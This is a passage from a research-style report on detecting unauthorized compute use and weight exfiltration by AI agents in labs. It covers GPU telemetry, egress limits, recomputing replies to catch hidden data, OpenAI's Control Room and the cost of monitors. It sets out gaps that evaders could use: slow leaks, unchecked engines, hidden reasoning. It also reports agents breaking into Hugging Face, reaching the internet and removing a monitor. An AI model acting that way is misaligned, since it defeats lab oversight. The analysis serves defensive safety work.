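- The monitor reads the counters by a route that other software cannot tamper with.
- The hardware signs the readings so that nobody can replace them or reuse old ones.
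- Attestation confirms that the monitoring program and the classifier are the approved versions.

A privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and even the H100 has no built-in way to keep sealed logs, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

Inside a lab, the assumption is more reasonable for agents with less access. An agent that can only submit jobs is much like a customer renting GPUs from a cloud company. It controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, so it normally can't change what the host reports. An agent with administrator rights over the hosts, like a human administrator, is in the position of a data center's owner.

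Agents that help maintain the monitoring software, and the engineers they work for, could interfere without any special rights over the hosts. An agent could also stop an alarm from reaching anyone, as happened in one of OpenAI's October cases.

Readings taken outside the chip can be used to check the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the plug. Some disguised training jobs also made the rest of the computer work much harder, which showed up in the plug's readings but not in the GPU's.

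Data centers already have similar equipment. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a monitoring system for large computing clusters that collects power readings from a separate management processor in each server and from meters on the outlets that supply the servers. A lab could compare the two sets of readings, but the comparison would be independent only if the same agents couldn't administer both sources.

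Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't use the chip's software. They note that an outside authority would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A lab already has physical access, but it would have to install and maintain a probe for each GPU it wanted to monitor.

#### Measuring how busy an untrusted chip is

Monfared and colleagues consider a harder case, in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. In their method, another computer, the challenger, sends the GPU a fresh puzzle that takes a known amount of work, then checks the answer and how long it took to arrive. The method doesn't use the counters. Different puzzles test the chip's capacity for parallel work, sequential work and matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models. A separate test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

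The challenger averages the time over many rounds and compares it with a limit:

average time per round ≤ 1 ÷ minimum rate of rounds

If the minimum is two rounds per second, for example, the GPU must average no more than half a second per round. A slower result suggests that the chip is busy with something else, or that another machine is solving the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

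The method measures how busy a chip is, so it can't distinguish training from inference, let alone approved inference from a rogue deployment. It also takes computing time away from real jobs and can use considerable power. Its most natural use in a lab would be to confirm that chips the scheduler lists as idle really are idle, a check that compute accounting requires anyway.

### Tests on production clusters

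No public test appears to have measured how often a classifier finds unauthorized AI jobs on a working cluster. Rahman and Tajdari ran their own workloads on machines they had chosen. Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, *Wave* and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also relied on controlled experiments, the last using a single GPU.

The work closest in purpose is *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), by Copos and Peisert, who wanted to help administrators of scientific computing clusters spot misuse. They measured the power draw of a production rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and tried to identify which program was running. Precision and recall for most programs reached as high as 90 percent when the rack ran one program at a time. Programs running together are harder to tell apart because a single reading combines their power draw. Copos and Peisert did not analyze attempts to hide a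 program.

Two years later, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released labeled data from a real cluster, with more than 17,000 GPU recordings of jobs that used ten neural network models. It was part of a broader data-center challenge whose aims included identifying policy violations, according to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022). But the organizers' two tasks were to classify workloads and to reduce carbon emissions, and neither required finding jobs that broke the rules.

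Power measurements of a whole building would be the easiest to collect, since one meter could cover thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs when many chips train a model together. In simulated power data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They had no measurements from a real data center.

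Their simulation also shows why the method would not suit a lab looking for small jobs. The training run they tried to detect accounted for 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the other 10 percent and ran in the background whether or not the large run was present. A hidden job on a few chips would be smaller still, and its signal would be lost among theirs.

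More recent work on production clusters suggests that collecting the data is not the main obstacle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) gathered per-second readings from each GPU in a large academic AI cluster and used the scheduler's records to match each reading to a job. A lab would need to do the same to compare a job's activity with its recorded description. However, the researchers were studying wasted energy and did not look for jobs with false descriptions.

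*INSIGHT-HPC* comes closest to a detection test on real operating data. It used 79 days of readings from a production system, with 29 failures that operators had recorded and 140 faults that the researchers introduced deliberately. It achieved an F1 score of 0.862, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed faults and false alarms lower the score. But misuse is harder to define than a fault such as overheating, because a rogue deployment on a healthy server may not change the readings from normal.

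## Research on stopping model weights from leaving the data center

Chip-hours and chip readings would probably not reveal theft of model weights, because copying a file takes almost no computation. But the copy has to leave the building, either over a network or on a physical device.

### Why size helps the defender

Most secrets that thieves want, such as passwords, emails and source code, are small enough to copy quickly. Model weights are much larger. The minimum time for a theft over the network is:

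transfer time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate

As an illustration, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | About 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | About 116 days |

At the fastest of these rates, a theft that began on Friday evening would finish before staff returned on Monday. At the slowest, the security team would have nearly four months to notice, and the model might have lost much of its value by the time the theft was complete.

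An egress limit restricts data leaving a data center to a low rate or a low total. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The limit would still apply to an agent with administrator rights over every server in the building, as long as the agent couldn't change the equipment that enforces it.

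### Published uses and designs

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reports that the company put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its model weights. With these controls, security systems can block outbound traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights. Anthropic called this control more experimental than its other new measures, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights. It expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its other security. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

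Anthropic also reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It described the limits as a step toward possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection.

The security standard these controls were meant to meet does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request temporarily, access to systems that process weights. An agent running under such a person's account would have much the same access. The limit might still stop that agent, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would.

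*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for data centers that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It calls for hardware that physically caps the data leaving the area where the weights are, so that a theft would fail even if nobody noticed the attempt. The first revision concentrates on measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as construction and hardware purchases.

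Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Greenblatt, sketches how a data center could limit outgoing data. All data cables would pass through one entrance, and the outgoing cables would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, even if every other restriction failed. Splitters on the fiber-optic lines would feed several separate data counters. Some of these would be simple devices with no internet connection and a display that staff read in person. Greenblatt isn't a security expert and spent about four hours on the post, but the basic idea suits a lab that worries about its own agents, because a counter with no network connection is hard for any program to reach and simple enough for people to understand all of its code.

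### The output a model service has to send

A lab can't set the limit on outgoing data too low, because the model's replies have to reach customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that data centers serving models often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with the outside. If a service legitimately sends 500 gigabytes a day, a limit high enough to allow that would also let a terabyte out in two days. Someone who controlled the server could hide other data in that output.

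How much this matters depends on how large a model's lifetime output is compared with its weights. Greenblatt argued in 2024 that the two would be roughly comparable for a lab's best model. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers wanted far more output than that from the best model, the lab would probably do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Much of what a model processes is also prompt text, which doesn't have to leave the data center.

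Greenblatt illustrated this with a hypothetical future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, it would produce 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens in all. That output could be larger or smaller than the weights, depending on how far the lab can compress it.

| Bits sent per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
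| About 17 (no compression) | About 1,700 terabytes | 17 times as large |
| 1 | 100 terabytes | The same size |
| 0.1 | 10 terabytes | One tenth |

To compress the output, the lab would keep a weaker model on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, and the protected side sends only enough information to correct the predictions. The weaker model also runs outside the protected area, so the lab must accept the risk of losing it. In an experiment with small models, Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger compressed output to below one bit per token. Redwood Research thought that reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably.

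*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests a way to send far less data across the boundary. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model inside answers them, sending ten bits in total, and the small model revises its draft. On problems that only larger models had solved, this fixed 23 to 72 percent of the small model's mistakes on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

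Those figures overstate how well the method works. The large model could see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't do with a real customer. Much of the improvement also came from the small model checking its own work. When the small model answered its own questions, it did better on one set of competition mathematics problems than when the large model answered them (10.8 percent against 6.9 percent), and nearly as well on several others. The study did not test open-ended writing. Compression that preserves the exact text is closer to practical use. Adapting the weaker model to the topic of a conversation halved the compressed size, from 18 to 9 percent of the original.

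The ratio may have become less favorable since 2024. A later comment under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, apparently from Greenblatt, said the idea looked somewhat less compelling because labs had begun to favor smaller models that generate more text. Reasoning models partly offset this, because most of the text they produce is reasoning that customers don't need to receive. Greenblatt originally estimated a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to breach the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defense.

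### Recomputing a sample of the output

If a lab can't make its output small enough to prevent weight theft, it can check that the output is what the model would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* develops this approach for an attacker who fully controls the server that runs the model.

The study models the problem as a game. The attacker receives a random string of bits as long as the weights and must use the server's replies to send it to an accomplice outside. A warden examines each reply and may flag it. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string and the warden flags nothing. A good warden rarely flags honest replies and leaves the attacker with almost no better chance of winning than by guessing.

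Rinberg and colleagues want an attacker either to get caught or to leak the weights so slowly that the stolen model is obsolete by the time the copy is complete. They don't try to reduce the hidden data to zero, because established results in cryptography suggest that no practical check could.

The warden relies on a feature of how language models write. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program then draws one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, another machine should draw the same token. The check therefore has three steps:

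1. A trusted system logs every prompt and reply, with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks replies at random and recomputes them with its own copy of the weights.
3. Security staff investigate replies that differ too much from the recomputed version.

#### Honest runs that differ

As with re-runs of declared jobs, results may not match exactly even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the program draws.

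Rinberg and colleagues tested how reproducible a model's output is by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. Of the distinct opening sequences of tokens in the replies, about 95 percent were always followed by the same token. The figure was 99.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B running on a machine the researchers controlled.

The verification server therefore scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it. A token that scores well is "safe". A token that scores badly is "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices anyway, and "dangerous" if it did not. This limits how much information each token can carry:

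maximum hidden bits per token = log<sub>2</sub>(number of tokens the check would accept)

If the check would accept only one token, that position can carry no hidden data. If it would accept eight, the position can carry at most three bits. Without the check, any of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary could appear there, and the limit would be about 16 bits.

#### Leakage and cost

The researchers tested four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the maximum leakage by more than 99.5 percent. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Real leaks would probably be slower, because this is the maximum rate for any attacker. The maximum rises in proportion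 to traffic, so a theft could take about 20 days if the service sent ten terabytes a day.

Checking a reply takes less compute than writing it. The server that writes a reply produces one token at a time, whereas the verification server already has the whole reply and can process all of it at once, which uses the chips three to five times as efficiently when conversations are short. The verification server also needs to check only a sample of replies. If an attacker had tampered with 1 percent of replies, a random sample of 12,460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least 100 tampered ones. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages, so this sample is about 0.0025 percent of a day's total. The lab would also have to pay for separate, well-protected machines, and the study does not measure that cost.

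Investigating false alarms could cost more than the computing needed for the check. The paper's abstract says the check wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of honest tokens, but its list of contributions gives the rate as 0.01 percent. If errors were independent, an honest reply of 500 tokens would have a 99 percent chance of containing at least one false flag at a rate of 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance at 0.01 percent. Even at the lower rate, about 600 replies in a sample of 12,460 would contain a false flag. A lab can't investigate each of those, so it has to decide how many flags, over how many replies, justify an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave that decision to the lab.

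### Adding up evidence over time

A statistical test usually limits the chance of a false alarm for only one look at the data. If a monitor repeats the test after every reply, it will eventually raise a false alarm on a server that isn't leaking weights. The lab can make each test stricter to prevent this, but then an attacker who leaks the weights slowly may never leave enough evidence in any one reply. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem with a test that the lab can check after every reply, indefinitely.

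Their monitor looks for replies in which a token differs from the recomputed one even though the recomputed choice was a clear winner, which rounding seldom causes. It first learns from honest replies how often this happens. Then it keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier replies.

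For example, suppose *q* is 10 percent and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On an honest server with a mismatch in 10 percent of replies, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If mismatches become more common, it does. The actual monitor keeps seven such scores, with different definitions of a clear winner, and averages them.

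The alarm sounds when the average reaches 200. A theorem from 1939 implies that the chance of this ever happening on an honest server is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent in case they estimated the honest rates too low, so the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's entire life is at most 1 percent. A lab that ran a separate monitor on each of 1,000 servers could expect up to ten false alarms in total, however long the monitors ran.

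#### What the monitor caught

The experiments covered four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each, the researchers calibrated the monitor on 250 honest replies, then built 1,000 test streams of 250 replies each by drawing repeatedly from a separate set. They simulated an attacker who did not know the seed and a stronger one who did. The stronger attacker leaked data at three rates, the lowest about 0.01 bits per token and the highest between 0.03 and 0.05.

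| Model | Alarms, attacker without the seed | Alarms, attacker with the seed, slowest leak | Alarms, attacker with the seed, fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. Keeping the seed away from the server that runs the model therefore makes a large difference.

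The monitor nearly always missed the stronger attacker on the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. On honest servers, these models had three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two, which made an attacker harder to detect. The mismatches may occur because small rounding differences change which parts the model uses, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because four models are too few to establish it.

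The leaks that the monitor missed were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens to send. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would take nearly three years to produce that many tokens, even if the attacker used all of its output. Neither an egress limit nor this monitor offers much protection for a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, which is about 30 billion times smaller than the weights. A lab that encrypts its weights therefore has to guard the key in other ways, for instance by releasing it only to attested programs.

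For comparison, the researchers also tested the earlier scoring method with a rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The rule flagged at least 98 percent of honest streams and missed the weaker attacker entirely. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed that rule, but it does confirm that scores for individual tokens are of little use without a sound way to combine them.

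The lifetime guarantee holds only if the server was honest during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software have stayed the same since. A busy service might not meet these conditions, because a change in what customers ask about could be enough to require recalibration. The server in the experiments processed one request at a time, but commercial servers process many together, which Rinberg and colleagues identify as the most common source of numerical differences. Honest servers could therefore produce more mismatches in practice, which could make an attacker harder to detect.

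### What the checks depend on

Both studies assume that the attacker controls the server that runs the model but not the one that checks its replies. The verification server needs its own trustworthy copy of the weights and code, and the log must record exactly what left the data center. The attacker cannot know in advance which replies the verification server will check.

Inside a lab, the same agents might work on both servers, which would undermine the first assumption. The verification server is easier to protect, though, because it doesn't have to be fast, so its code can stay simple and people can review every change. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that separate teams could run several verification servers, or that a lab could restore the code from before a suspected break-in. Because the verification server also holds the weights, they propose blocking everything it sends except its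 verdicts.

Neither study tested a model close in size to a frontier lab's best models. Nothing in the method rules out larger models, but the amount of honest variation depends on the model, hardware and software together, so each lab would have to measure its own. Many services also speed up text generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues explain how to extend their check to this technique but did not test the extension, and they expect that some versions would leave more room for hidden data. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies, but neither reports results from Anthropic's service.

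The check also detects only tampering with the server. It shows that the approved model produced a reply in the normal way, so it would pass text that the model was inclined to write. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior, which is one of the cases a lab worried about its agents would most want to cover.

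Model weights can also leave by routes other than customer replies. The same study lists developers' machines, backup systems, signals such as the timing of messages, and theft of the hardware as separate problems. An agent with an engineer's permissions is more likely to have access to development tools and shared storage than to the program that sends replies to customers. Recomputing replies does not cover those routes, but an egress limit does if it applies to every connection out of the building.

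#### Weights that stay inside

None of these controls would catch a rogue internal deployment, because the weights stay in the lab. The verification server samples only logged replies from the approved service, so it would never check replies from a second copy of the model running elsewhere in the cluster.

Greenblatt acknowledged this gap in 2024, writing that attackers could hack the data center and run the model there unmonitored instead of stealing it. Greenblatt considered this "considerably less bad than full exfiltration", but still a potentially huge problem. In a later ranking of threats from AI systems themselves, Greenblatt rated unmonitored use inside the data center as worse than exfiltration.

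Redwood Research's 2024 design could help a little by limiting the data that passes between an inner data center, which holds the weights, and an outer one next to it, where the lab's researchers work. An agent in the outer data center would then need a long time to copy the weights onto chips there. In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply defending the proposal concedes that such a copy would still be possible, but notes that the lab would at least control the chips it ran on. The limit would not stop an agent from running a copy on the inner data center's own chips, where the weights already are.

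## Control systems that labs say they run

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, acts at the inference engine, the program that runs a model on the chips and produces its replies. An extra copy of a model running inside the data center sends no weights out, but it still needs an inference engine. Control Room is part of a set of controls that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nearly everything public about these controls comes from OpenAI, directly or through news reports.

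### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room covers the jobs in OpenAI's research clusters that use a model's output. These include evaluations, data processing, and the part of training in which a model attempts tasks so that a grader can score the attempts. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), gives the sequence:

1. A job asks for model output, and the inference engine checks whether that job has permission to run.
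2. A model monitor reads the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a possible problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
4. The next time the engine checks the job's permission, it learns that the job has been stopped and refuses to produce any more output.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the engine stores Control Room's recent responses in a temporary cache instead of checking permission every time. A job that recently had permission can therefore continue until the stored response expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

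Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that if it breaks, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse requests until it is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop every job under the fail-closed rule, including its own. An ordinary outage also stops research. According to 凤凰网, the rule covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs. Services for customers run on a separate, more centralized system with its own means of shutting models down.

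The stop also doesn't depend on researchers' code. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the inference infrastructure enforces it, whether or not a program has its own stop function. In one of the October cases, an agent removed the monitor from a program it was moving. Rewriting a program in the same way would not disable Control Room's stop, although somebody would still have to notice the problem and order the stop.

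#### What 35 seconds leaves out

OpenAI was much slower to stop an agent that gained limited internet access during a training exercise on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The job ended about two and a half hours after that (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

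The difference could matter a great deal in a theft of weights. At 10 megabytes a second, someone could copy about 90 gigabytes in two and a half hours, or 9 percent of a one-terabyte model, but only 0.35 gigabytes in 35 seconds.

But the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. Public accounts of the September case don't separate the time staff spent deciding from the time they spent shutting the job down. If they took two hours to decide, Control Room would have saved only the last half hour. Under rules that OpenAI published in August, its systems are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even when everyone follows these rules, detection and judgment can take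 an hour, about 100 times as long as the stop.

OpenAI stops a job without waiting for a human decision in one situation, when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. The system also pages the security team. The automatic stop works because no model in the offline research environment should ever reach the internet. Unauthorized compute use rarely has such a clear sign. A job that nobody requested can use the same tools, data and chips as a requested one, so a person who knows what the team is working on will often need to decide whether to stop it.

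### Jobs that Control Room would miss

Control Room tracks workloads in software and can stop them by refusing inference. This is effective against an agent that needs an approved engine for each new thought and command, but much less so against anything that can continue without the engine.

| Unauthorized use | Effect of a stop order |
|---|---|
| An agent pursuing its own project inside a tracked job | The agent can produce no further commands |
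| A program the agent started earlier, such as a cryptocurrency miner | None on the program itself; staff must end it separately |
| Fine-tuning on a fixed set of text, with no sampling | None, because training of this kind requests no output from an inference engine |
| A second copy of a model on an engine that doesn't check with Control Room | None; staff must find the engine and shut it down |

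In the ROME case, halting the agent's output might not have ended mining already under way. An administrator would also have had to kill the process on the host, or the scheduler would have had to cancel the job.

Attested hardware would help most with the last row. If the lab released the key to its weights only to approved engines that include the permission check, an agent's own engine could not read the weights, even if the agent had administrator rights on the host.

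The miner needs no key, but compute accounting might reveal it if it used enough chips. An agent pursuing its own project inside a tracked job would pass both checks, so in that case OpenAI depends on the monitor that reads what the agent is doing. Hardware controls could also offer little protection if an agent could change the list of approved engines or the list of permitted jobs.

### Research clusters without internet access

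OpenAI's other main change was to cut its research clusters off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an offline environment for training and evaluating frontier models. 日本時事新聞 reports that it has three layers:

- A sandbox limits what the model is allowed to do.
- A virtual machine further separates the work from the computer underneath.
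- Network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

In August OpenAI said its network controls follow the principle that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. In July, breaking into a single shared service had been enough. The company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. OpenAI also had its strongest models test the new boundaries, and the models found weaknesses.

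OpenAI twice halted some of its research to tighten its controls. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked the workloads one at a time, and in mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to the new environment. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

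Keeping a cluster offline makes it far harder to copy weights out over the network. It would also make cryptocurrency mining pointless, because a miner has to communicate with the outside to earn anything. But a rogue internal deployment could run just as well offline, because it needs no outside connection.

A cluster with no outgoing cable would have a hardware-level control in the strict sense. Cloud boundaries usually consist of settings, which somebody with sufficient rights over the cloud account can change. Such accounts need protection too, since agents obtained administrator rights in OpenAI's rented cluster in July. Several independent layers make one bad setting less serious, but they are weaker than a physical gap.

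#### When agents receive employees' permissions

The isolation ends before most employees start using a model for their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

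| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated clusters | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter in research. The models have not finished their safety training or review. Research setups can be much larger than anything customers use, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reads individually.

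These are good reasons, but they mean that containment is strongest before agents get an employee's permissions. An agent that can submit jobs under an engineer's account, read the source code and send messages falls in the second row, where OpenAI relies mainly on the model's good behavior and on software that evaluates its actions.

Before a model enters this stage, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees who use Codex must by default have Auto-Review turned on, which judges potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. This helps if the user understands the action and pays attention. A user waiting for a 12-hour experiment to start may approve a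 request for more GPUs without asking why the agent needs them.

OpenAI monitors all frontier-model inference at this stage, particularly for attempts to take data out or send confidential information to unauthorized destinations. Its general account of its defenses also lists egress controls and an insider-risk program. The focus on data leaving makes sense now that the model is online. Unauthorized work on the company's own chips is a less obvious target for monitoring, and the published description covers it in less detail.

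#### Safety cases before training continues

Labs need a standard for deciding when the safeguards above are good enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a lab have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

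OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company aspires to make a full safety case but says it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

In a safety case covering unauthorized compute use, a lab would have to argue that it would probably notice a hidden job. A convincing argument would include how often the lab misses such jobs, because describing the controls does not establish how well they work. The published incident reports do not include this rate. The lab could estimate it by planting harmless test jobs and counting how many its staff and systems found, much as Kimpson recommends testing a power monitor on work that it should flag.

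### Paying for model monitors

Monitoring by models is a large part of the cost of these systems, and OpenAI uses several stages to reduce it. In the first, small detectors called activation classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything concerning to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the available reasoning, the actions and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

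In August OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. That is not 20 percent of all the company's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that, according to a spokesperson, the cost reflects internal research. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of its chips that do monitored work, and the total depends on it:

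monitoring cost = 0.20 × chips doing monitored inference

A 10,000-chip cluster with 500 chips on monitored inference would need the equivalent of another 100 chips, or 1 percent of the cluster. With 5,000 chips on monitored inference, it would need another 1,000, or 10 percent.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring quickly. Before the July incident, it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools. By November, the company reported monitoring all frontier inference in research and internal deployment. If the overhead is still about 20 percent, monitoring now uses more resources in total.

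The hardware-level alternatives range from almost free to impractical for continuous use:

| Control | Reported overhead |
|---|---|
| Standard GPU telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Too small to measure |
| Confidential computing for well-configured inference (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1–3% |
| Confidential computing for training on eight GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | About 10–13% |
| Model monitors (OpenAI) | About 20% of monitored inference |
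| Detailed GPU profiling with *Wave* | 1,200–5,300% |

These numbers measure different things, so the table doesn't show which control is the better value. Still, cost seems a poor reason to neglect telemetry or attestation for inference, given what OpenAI already spends on monitors.

### Model monitors and hardware compared

The argument for accepting a 20 percent overhead is that a monitor can identify what a job is for. Two jobs might each run the same model on 16 chips. In the first, someone has asked the model to check a colleague's training code. In the second, an agent is using the model to work out how to make the agent's own failed task look finished. The power readings, chip-hours and attestation reports could be the same for both, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might tell them apart within a few sentences.

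The monitor might also misjudge what it reads, since an agent that sincerely believes it has permission can sound convincing. False alarms are disruptive when the monitor can pause work. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000 each day, a project with 10,000 agents would produce ten false alarms a day, and reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take five hours of staff time. OpenAI has not given a false-alarm rate alongside its cost estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether this example is too pessimistic.

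In long tasks, actions that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user never wanted. A hidden job could easily develop this way, since an agent that requests slightly more computing at each of 40 steps may never make a request that stands out. Before OpenAI restored limited internal access to the long-running model it had paused, it added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, or trajectory, and gave users more visibility and control.

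#### A source of evidence that is getting weaker

Monitors work best when a model writes down what it intends to do, as many of the agents did in July. OpenAI tests for this property, which it calls monitorability, during training and before release. For example, it says a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

Future agents may show less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI's activation classifiers may partly compensate, since they examine the model's internal activity and don't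 need it to write anything. But the later stages of the system, which decide whether an alert is serious, still draw on whatever reasoning is available.

Hardware readings don't have this weakness, because power draw and chip-hours can be measured just as accurately as models get better at reasoning silently. This is the best argument for investing in hardware-level controls now, while monitors still work fairly well. However, hardware readings could not replace monitors for judging what an inference job is for.

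#### Covering each other's gaps

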